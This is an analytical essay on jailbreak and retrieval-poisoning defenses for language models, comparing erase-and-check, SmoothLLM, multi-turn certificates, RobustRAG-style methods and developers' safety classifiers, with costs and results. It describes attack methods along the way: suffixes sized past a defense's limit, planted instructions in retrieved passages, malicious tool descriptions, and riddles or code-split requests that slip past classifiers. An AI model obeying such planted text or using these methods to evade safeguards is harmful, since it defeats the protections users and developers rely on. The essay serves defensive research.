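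This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as evidence that a particular prompt is safe. The objection is weaker for jailbreak certificates, which researchers calculate from known harmful requests. Erase-and-check, for example, has a certified detection rate for one kind of request, not a radius for each incoming prompt.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend giving only trusted people access to the certificates. With erase-and-check, for example, an attacker who learns the maximum erase length can add a suffix one token longer. The proof still holds for shorter suffixes, but the attacker has no reason to use them.

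Cullen and colleagues are also concerned about how people understand words such as "certified" and "guarantee". A company that believes its model is provably robust may neglect other defenses. They don't show that companies have done this, but they call for research on how such claims affect users' expectations.

The best argument for a narrow proof is that it permanently rules out a class of attacks. Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial improvement has value, but think that false confidence could outweigh it. The argument is fairly strong for erase-and-check. Several uncertified defenses lost nearly all their protection when Chen and colleagues designed suffixes to beat them. This can't happen to erase-and-check within its limits, so its operator can stop testing short suffixes and focus on other attacks.

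GCG takes over an hour of GPU time to find a suffix, whereas a person can reword a request in a minute. Blocking suffixes won't protect a system much if rewording already works, but it is a useful addition to defenses that handle rewording.

### Certifying a whole conversation

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to certify all the turns of a conversation together. A turn is one message from the user and the model's answer to it. They bound the probability that k turns in a row are safe against an attacker who reads each answer before writing the next message.

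The simplest bound assumes that every possible turn is safe with probability at least p, so all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this gives about 60% for ten turns and 8% for 50.

To improve on this, Liu and colleagues sort conversations into clusters of similar content, which they call modes. They estimate one probability of safety for turns that stay within a mode and another for turns that move to a different mode. The composition bound multiplies these probabilities along the worst path the conversation could take. In their example, turns within a mode are safe 98% of the time and moves between modes 70% of the time. A 20-turn conversation with three moves is then safe with probability at least

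0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 24%.

The limit of three moves is important. If the attacker could change mode on every turn, the bound would fall below 0.1%.

The second idea, safety persistence, uses a safety margin, the distance from the current state of the conversation to the nearest unsafe one. A system is (α, β)-persistent if, with probability at least β, the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. This must hold from every safe state and against every permitted attacker. The next k turns are therefore all safe with probability at least βᵏ.

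Liu and colleagues say that this improves on pᵏ when β is larger than p, but their definitions make that impossible. Persistence requires the next turn to be safe and to keep enough of the margin. The probability of both can't exceed the probability of a safe turn alone, so β can be at most p. For Llama 2, they report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78, but β is larger there only because both numbers are estimates.

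The headline results have a related problem. They come from a formula that combines both ideas and equals the composition bound multiplied by an extra β for every change of mode, so the combined bound can't be higher than the composition bound. But for five turns on Llama 2, Liu and colleagues report 36% for the combined bound and 34% for the composition bound.

The table shows their combined bounds and the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe under an attack that gradually escalates.

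| Model | Certified, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Certified, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

These would be weak guarantees even if the calculations were correct. The best model's certified chance of staying safe for ten turns is only about one in three, and Llama 2's bound for 20 turns is 2%.

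The guarantee is also narrow, covering only attacks that change at most five characters of a fixed reference message in each turn. This allows for typos in a scripted conversation, but real multi-turn attackers choose what to ask next. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but note that measured safety stayed above the certified bounds even under the escalating attack. They suggest that their method captures something more general than resistance to typos.

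The test gives little support for that idea. It imitates Crescendo, an attack that starts with innocent questions and adapts to the model's answers, but it uses fixed templates that don't adapt. Liu and colleagues call their version weaker and write that the original achieved near-perfect success against commercial models in fewer than ten turns. An attack that strong would leave almost no ten-turn conversations safe, so the 32% for GPT-4o would not hold against it.

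The estimates also don't match the definition of persistence, because sampling 100 cases per mode, as Liu and colleagues do, can't establish what happens from every safe state and against every attacker. They build the modes from 500 safe conversations, which may not resemble the ones an attacker would create. With samples this small, even a model that passed all 100 trials would have a 95% lower bound on β of about 0.97, which guarantees only a 55% chance of staying safe over 20 turns.

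Another approach is to certify how often a model fails rather than cover the worst case. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts or conversations. In one example, a program links harmful questions with similar meanings and creates conversations by following random paths between them. The tester runs the model on a sample from that distribution and calculates a confidence interval for its failure rate. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that some failures are inevitable with so many possible inputs, and that statistical guarantees are the strongest attainable for deployed systems.

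This method doesn't count edits, so it can handle ordinary language and conversations with several turns. But an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random, so a low failure rate is only weak evidence of security. A high rate is more informative, because an attacker could use the same prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one set of adversarial prompts.

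### Text planted by third parties

A jailbreaker writes the whole prompt, so a limit on how much they can change is artificial. The limit is more realistic in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The user asks an honest question, and the attacker controls only some of the passages, where they might plant a false claim (poisoning) or an instruction to the model (prompt injection). Getting one malicious page into the top ten search results is much easier than getting six there.

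Counting tokens would still be a poor way to limit this attacker, because one web page can contain hundreds of them. Erase-and-check is also unsuited to this setting because it is designed to detect harmful requests, and here the request is harmless and the user needs a correct answer.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, count corrupted passages instead and let the attacker write anything in them. One version of their defense, RobustRAG, works as follows:

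1. Ask the model to answer the question from each passage separately.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer, and count how many answers contain each one.
3. Keep the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
4. Ask the model the question again, giving it these keywords but none of the passages.

Suppose the user asks for the highest mountain, and one of ten passages falsely says it is Mount Fuji. That passage can add at most one to the count for "Fuji". If the threshold is two and no other answer mentions Fuji, the final prompt won't include "Fuji".

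To certify an answer, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords one malicious passage could affect. Common keywords stay whatever the attacker does, and rare ones are dropped even with one extra count, so the attacker controls only those in between. The procedure runs the model on every combination of these and takes the worst answer as the guarantee. If there are more than 15 such keywords, it certifies nothing.

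The table shows results on 100 questions per test, with one of ten passages corrupted. The ranges cover two models and, for short answers, a second version of RobustRAG that combines the model's next-token probabilities.

| Test | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 53–62% | 26–36% |

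A certified accuracy of 38% means that the system answers 38 of the 100 questions correctly whatever the attacker writes in the corrupted passage, even if they know everything about the defense. This guarantees that the answers are correct, not just unchanged by the attack. But the scoring counts an answer as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in it, so if the reference answer is Everest, an answer that names both Everest and Fuji would pass.

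RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of actual prompt injection attacks on the short-answer version of RealtimeQA, from 66–97% without a defense to 5–15% with it.

RobustRAG's guarantee disappears when half of the passages are corrupt. It can fail with far fewer corrupt passages if few passages contain the answer, because useful honest passages have to outnumber malicious ones. Reading passages separately also makes it hard to answer questions that require combining several of them. The guarantee covers only the final text, so a model that could send emails while reading a passage might follow a planted instruction before the results were combined.

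### Later RAG certificates make stronger assumptions

RobustRAG loses information when it reduces passages to keywords or next-token probabilities. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by choosing which passages to trust and giving them to the model in full. The model first answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. *ReliabilityRAG* then keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked search results.

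Shen and colleagues' theorem allows up to a fifth of the passages to be malicious. If the contradiction detector is accurate enough, the probability of keeping only honest passages approaches 100% as the number of passages grows, but the required accuracy rises too. With ten passages, two of them malicious, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction for fewer than one in 16 honest pairs. With 20 passages, four of them malicious, the limit is one in 32. The detector they use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests have three possible labels, so the scores don't directly give the error rates in the theorem, and they don't show that the detector meets the requirement.

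Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack has to change the answer, so it should contradict the honest passages. This is reasonable when the attack plants a false fact, but a planted instruction to give the correct answer and add a malicious link might not contradict anything.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng et al., 2026) compares the embeddings of many small groups of passages and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. The method relies on most groups containing no poisoned passages. With ten passages in groups of two, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21, fewer than half, are clean if three are.

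The certificate from Tan and colleagues limits how far poisoned passages can move the combined embedding. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the theorem doesn't establish how large a shift would make the answer wrong. They also write that they don't need clean and poisoned passages to be strictly separate in the embedding space, but later assume separability to argue that the chosen cluster is clean. In tests with a fifth of the passages poisoned, they report 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate, but the certificate doesn't guarantee these figures.

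Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) state the separation assumption openly in *RAGSentinel*. They measure how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model and remove the outliers. They prove that only honest passages remain if most passages are honest and the poisoned ones affect that model's internal state differently enough. They don't claim that every false passage will differ in this way, and they assume that the attacker can't query the separate model. RobustRAG's guarantee needs neither the separation assumption nor the limit on queries. RAGSentinel lets a defender keep whole passages, but its guarantee, like SmoothLLM's, depends on a condition about the attack.

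### SmoothLLM against malicious tools

AI agents often choose from a large catalog of tools, such as programs that check email addresses or look up stock prices. A retriever finds the tools that best match the user's request, and the language model decides which of them to call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Allies to Adversaries*, added malicious tools to such a catalog. In the descriptions, they claimed that the agent had to call the malicious tool before any other, and they included a suffix, tuned with a relative of GCG, that made the retriever more likely to pick the tool. They then tested SmoothLLM, swapping 5% of the characters.

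| Model | Defense | Malicious tool retrieved | Malicious tool called | Calls per retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | SmoothLLM | 42% | 40% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 99% | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | SmoothLLM | 31% | 19% | 60% |

SmoothLLM more than halved the number of malicious calls, mostly by keeping the malicious tool from reaching the model. When GPT-4o mini did receive the tool, it almost always called it. The typos probably broke the suffix but left the plain-English false claim readable. Wang and colleagues conclude that SmoothLLM mainly affects retrieval. This fits GPT-4o mini better than Llama 3, which also became less likely to call the tool once it was retrieved. The typos also made legitimate tools harder to retrieve.

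An attacker can also do without the suffix. Wang and colleagues tested another version of the attack, in which they filled the tool's description with the kinds of requests they wanted to intercept. The retriever picked this tool for 36% to 73% of the requests used to write the description, and for 5% to 26% of new ones. The description's average perplexity was 16, close to the 13 of genuine tools and far below the 267 of tools with a tuned suffix. They didn't test SmoothLLM against this version, but it contains no brittle suffix for typos to break.

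## Have developers adopted these defenses, and was cost the obstacle?

Anthropic and OpenAI say they protect their models with safety training, classifiers and monitoring. No known public document shows that either company runs smoothing or erase-and-check on users' prompts. Cost is a plausible reason to avoid SmoothLLM, which makes a large model answer every prompt several times. It is a poor explanation for not using erase-and-check, which in its simplest form needs only repeated runs of a small filter. Some researchers call repeated generation impractical, but no developer is known to have given cost as the reason, so that explanation is an inference.

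### What developers say they run

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI protects its GPT-6 Astra model from people who want help with cyberattacks. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs safety classifiers around it, and searches for abuse offline. With an earlier model, GPT-5.6, it introduced activation classifiers, which read the model's internal state as it works. OpenAI writes in that model's system card that these classifiers can intervene, and admits that its safeguards can create friction for harmless users. It also retests new models on old jailbreaks and runs a round-the-clock program to respond to new ones.

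Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use for unauthorized actions. This monitoring targets misbehavior by the model itself, not jailbreaks. Neither document mentions smoothing or erase-and-check, but both are summaries that leave the details to a longer system card.

Anthropic also relies heavily on classifiers. Its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5 described them as separate AI systems that detect misuse, including jailbreak attempts, and prevent the main model from responding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards for high-risk subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the technology. Its related-work section covers several kinds of classifier and monitor, but not SmoothLLM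 or erase-and-check.

The evidence for Meta and Google is second-hand. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two classifiers that Meta has released for others to use, Llama Guard and the much smaller Prompt Guard. Xu and colleagues list guardrails, filtered training data and safety training for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but don't say what the guardrails are. Neither account shows which defenses the two companies use in their own products today.

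A company could also run a defense without disclosing it. Developers have good reason to keep the details of their safeguards from attackers, and a classifier could check altered copies of a prompt without outsiders noticing. The public record therefore shows only that these companies haven't described using smoothing or erase-and-check.

### Ten answers to one chat request

Suppose a user sends a 500-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer. *Behold Mythos!* gives Claude Fable 5's launch prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so this exchange costs 3 cents. SmoothLLM with ten copies processes ten prompts and generates ten answers, which costs 30 cents, though the user sees only one answer. With two copies it costs 6 cents. The developer's own costs are presumably lower but grow in much the same way. A judge that looks for refusal phrases adds almost nothing,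 but one that is a large model adds the cost of processing every answer.

The delay depends on how many copies run at once. At 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 10 seconds, so ten answers generated one after another take 100 seconds. Generating them in parallel takes about 10 seconds but requires roughly ten times the computing capacity during that time.

Generating the answers in parallel doesn't restore streaming, which shows an answer word by word as the model writes it. Without SmoothLLM, a user can start reading almost immediately. SmoothLLM has to finish and judge enough answers to settle the vote before showing any, so the user sees nothing for most of those 10 seconds. The wait grows with the length of the answers, however much hardware the developer has.

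Because a model usually refuses in its first sentence, a defense can cut costs by voting on short response openings and then generating one full answer, as RESTA does with its 20-token vote. At the same prices, ten 20-token openings and one answer cost about 9 cents, mostly for reading the prompt ten extra times. The vote adds less than half a second.

### A long agent task

Agents require even more computation because they call the model many times, with more text to process each time. Suppose an agent needs 100 calls to finish a programming task and starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each call the model writes 500 tokens, and a tool then returns another 1,000.

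Developers keep this affordable by caching the model's internal results for text it has already read, so each call processes only the new text. The cached results are valid only up to the first change, because the model's internal state at each token depends on all the tokens before it. If SmoothLLM swaps 5% of the characters throughout the context, the first swap comes after about 20 characters on average, so the model has to reprocess nearly all the text for each altered copy.

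The table shows the number of tokens the model has to process over the whole task, with ten copies wherever the defense votes.

| Text the defense alters | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109,000 | 50,000 |
| Only the opening text, once | 199,000 | 54,500 |
| The new text in every call | 1.1 million | 500,000 |
| The whole context in every call | 84 million | 500,000 |

In the last row, a defended agent using ten copies processes more than 500 times as many tokens as an undefended one. The bill would rise by less than that, because reading a token costs less than writing one and cached text isn't free. Still, smoothing a long context multiplies the cost by far more than the number of copies.

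Voting once on the opening text adds only 9% to the tokens written, which a developer could probably accept. But it doesn't protect against instructions that the agent reads later in a web page or file. Altering only the new text in each call preserves the cache, but leaves an attack from an earlier call intact in the context.

Typos are also more harmful to an agent than to a chatbot. When 5% of characters are swapped, the file path "src/payment/retry.py" survives intact in about 36% of copies. In the others, the model has to infer the correct path or it will request a file that doesn't exist. The developer also can't run the whole task ten times and choose one result, because an agent with access to email might send a message on every run.

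### A small filter can run many times

Erase-and-check doesn't have this problem if it uses a small filter. By a common estimate, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. DistilBERT, the smaller of the two filters Kumar and colleagues tested, has about 66 million parameters. For a 500-token prompt and an erase length of 20, it processes about 10,300 tokens over 21 checks, which takes about 1.4 trillion operations. A chat model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 trillion operations to process the prompt and generate a 500-token answer, so the checks add about 1% to the computation.

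They also preserve streaming. The filter finishes before the chat model starts, and its 21 checks can run in parallel. Once the prompt passes, the chat model answers the original prompt, and the user sees the answer as it is written.

The checks take more computation if the defender chooses a larger filter or a broader threat model. With a 7-billion-parameter filter, such as the Llama 2 model Kumar and colleagues also tried, the same 21 checks would take about as much computation as the chat model's answer. Protecting against one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 9,811 checks of this prompt, which even with DistilBERT require 4.5 times as much computation as answering it.

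Several papers overlook the difference between rerunning a filter and rerunning the chat model. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, group erase-and-check with defenses that generate a response to every altered prompt. Xu and colleagues label the computation it needs "iterative", meaning that the target model runs inference several times. Robey and colleagues object that erase-and-check's complexity grows with the length of the prompt and is "intractable for most jailbreaking attacks". Their objection is fair for attacks that scatter tokens through the prompt or insert long blocks, but not for attacks that add a suffix.

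### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheap

The best evidence that developers care about overhead comes from Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to block. The first version, from 2025, added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic write that these figures "limited the deployment viability" of the system. SmoothLLM adds much more compute, about 100% with two copies of the prompt and about 900% with ten.

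Anthropic kept the approach and reduced its cost. The 2026 system works in two stages:

1. While the main model writes, a linear probe reads its internal activations and computes a harmfulness score at each token. The probe is a weighted sum of numbers the model has already produced, so it needs no second model.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the small Claude Haiku 4.5 model reads the exchange. The system combines both scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer if the result is too high.

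Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe passes only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which takes more computation.

The system scores the answer as it is generated, so it can stop a streamed answer partway through. It averages the probe's scores over recent tokens to avoid stopping an answer because of a single odd token. Cunningham and colleagues call this averaging "logit smoothing", but it does not alter prompts and is unrelated to randomized smoothing.

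They measured the cost of four designs relative to the previous generation. The middle column gives these costs as a share of the main model's cost, assuming the previous generation cost the 23% reported for the original system.

| Classifier system | Cost relative to previous generation | Estimated share of the model's cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 23% | 0.073% |
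| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 35% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025. The table's previous-generation system is a newer implementation than the original, which may explain why its refusal rate is far below 0.38%.

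The savings don't seem to have weakened the protection. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. With only one discovery, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to above that of the older system. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions, but experts outside the bounty program did find such jailbreaks for the design with a small and a larger classifier, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

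These classifiers are also narrower than SmoothLLM, which is meant to stop jailbreaks on any subject. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that wanted the same protection for fraud, harassment and everything else would have to train classifiers for those subjects too, and the refusal rate would probably rise.

### Measured delays disagree

Two measurements of SmoothLLM's delay differ by a factor of about five or six. Robey and colleagues reported about 4 seconds for ten copies on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Candogan and colleagues later ran ten copies with 10% of the characters altered, and each prompt took 19 to 20 seconds on Llama 2 and 23 to 25 seconds on Vicuna. Their own method, which decides from the probabilities of the first five output tokens, took less than 0.4 seconds.

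The length of the answers may matter as much as the number of copies. Candogan and colleagues also tested RA-LLM, a defense that drops random parts of the prompt and takes a vote. Like SmoothLLM, it averaged about ten runs per prompt, but it took only 4 seconds, probably because it needs only a short stretch of each answer to detect a refusal.

*Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails* compared nine defenses, four of them in two versions, on Llama 3 8B and found a much smaller delay. The slowest defenses generated long reasoning or used the model's gradients. SmoothLLM was the ninth fastest, in a middle group where most defenses added no more than about half a second. It needed no extra GPU memory because it doesn't load a second model. Differences in hardware, answer length and the number of copies run at once could explain the gap between half a second and 20 seconds.

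That comparison also suggests that speed wasn't SmoothLLM's main weakness. It came twelfth in an overall ranking that averages two scores for protection and one each for delay, memory and false alarms. A perfect delay score would move it up only to about tenth. Its average attack success rate was 30.3%, the highest of all the defenses and higher than the undefended model's 23.7%.

That poor average is due to one multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 22.7% without a defense to 89.3% with SmoothLLM. The paper doesn't explain the increase. Excluding ActorAttack, the average success rate is 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without a defense. It is fairer to say that SmoothLLM made little difference overall, although it reduced GCG's success rate from 13% to 2%.

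### Did cost decide it?

Candogan and colleagues come closest to saying that cost kept developers from adopting these defenses. They write that defenses based on altered copies of a prompt need so many runs that they are "not feasible in real-life applications". But they were introducing a faster rival, and they don't report that any company tried SmoothLLM and gave it up. Xu and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft, argue more mildly that defenses with several passes can multiply costs, add delay and complicate deployment. They are describing the field in general, not explaining a decision by Microsoft.

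Developers' choices suggest that cost matters but isn't decisive. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that this safety model, which reasons about whether content breaks a written policy, can be "time and compute-intensive". OpenAI therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal version of the model examines, and runs some checks in the background. But it also monitors all of Astra's tool use "with significant compute cost". Anthropic redesigned its classifiers when they were too expensive.

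Developers could reduce the computation smoothing requires in the same way. If a probe sent only 5.5% of traffic to a ten-copy vote, the extra generation would fall from 900% to about 50%. That is still more than twice the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, but a more selective probe could reduce it further. Developers would have reason to try this only if the vote caught jailbreaks that a classifier missed.

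The public accounts also leave out low-overhead defenses against suffixes. A perplexity filter needs one pass over the prompt and did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, and erase-and-check with a small filter adds about 1% overhead. OpenAI mentions neither in its two documents on Astra. If overhead were the main obstacle, developers should have adopted these defenses first.

A better explanation is that suffixes became a small part of the problem. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check do little against a persuasive role-play, and safety training has made some newer models resistant to suffixes without either defense. Xu and colleagues tested LLM-Adaptive, an attack that combines a written prompt with a suffix found by search. It succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. Among newer models, it succeeded 5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and never on o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 99% of the time on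 DeepSeek-V3.

Damage to ordinary answers probably also discouraged developers from adopting SmoothLLM, although they do accept some inconvenience to users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes that model's cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive. It quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, meaning no safeguard stepped in. But a classifier doesn't change the answers in those sessions, whereas standard SmoothLLM answers a damaged prompt every time.

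Developers can also improve a classifier after an attack gets through, for example by adding new jailbreaks to its training data. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could hide a request in pieces across a computer program, or have the model answer in riddles that look harmless without the question, so they had the classifier read the answer together with the prompt. With SmoothLLM, developers can raise N or q or change the type of alteration, but none of these changes trains the system to recognize a new pretext. Erase-and-check's filter can be retrained, but the retrained filter may work well enough without the erasing.

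### The defenders' reply

Robey and colleagues argue that smoothing takes little computation by the standards of the field. Smoothing an image classifier takes hundreds or thousands of runs, while SmoothLLM substantially reduced GCG's success with one extra run. They also note that GCG makes about 256,000 queries for each suffix.

Using two copies of each prompt removes much of the cost objection, at least for short chats, but it also weakens the vote and still prevents streaming. The comparison with the attacker's 256,000 runs works only for a single prompt. A service that receives 100 million prompts a day and adds one extra run to each would make that many extra runs in less than four minutes.

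The attacker can also choose an attack that uses fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues tested CodeAttacker, which puts a harmful request into a fixed code template, on Llama 3 8B. It used an average of 889 tokens per request and succeeded 57.5% of the time. They didn't test it against SmoothLLM, but answering ten altered copies of such a prompt would take the defender roughly ten times as many tokens as the attack.
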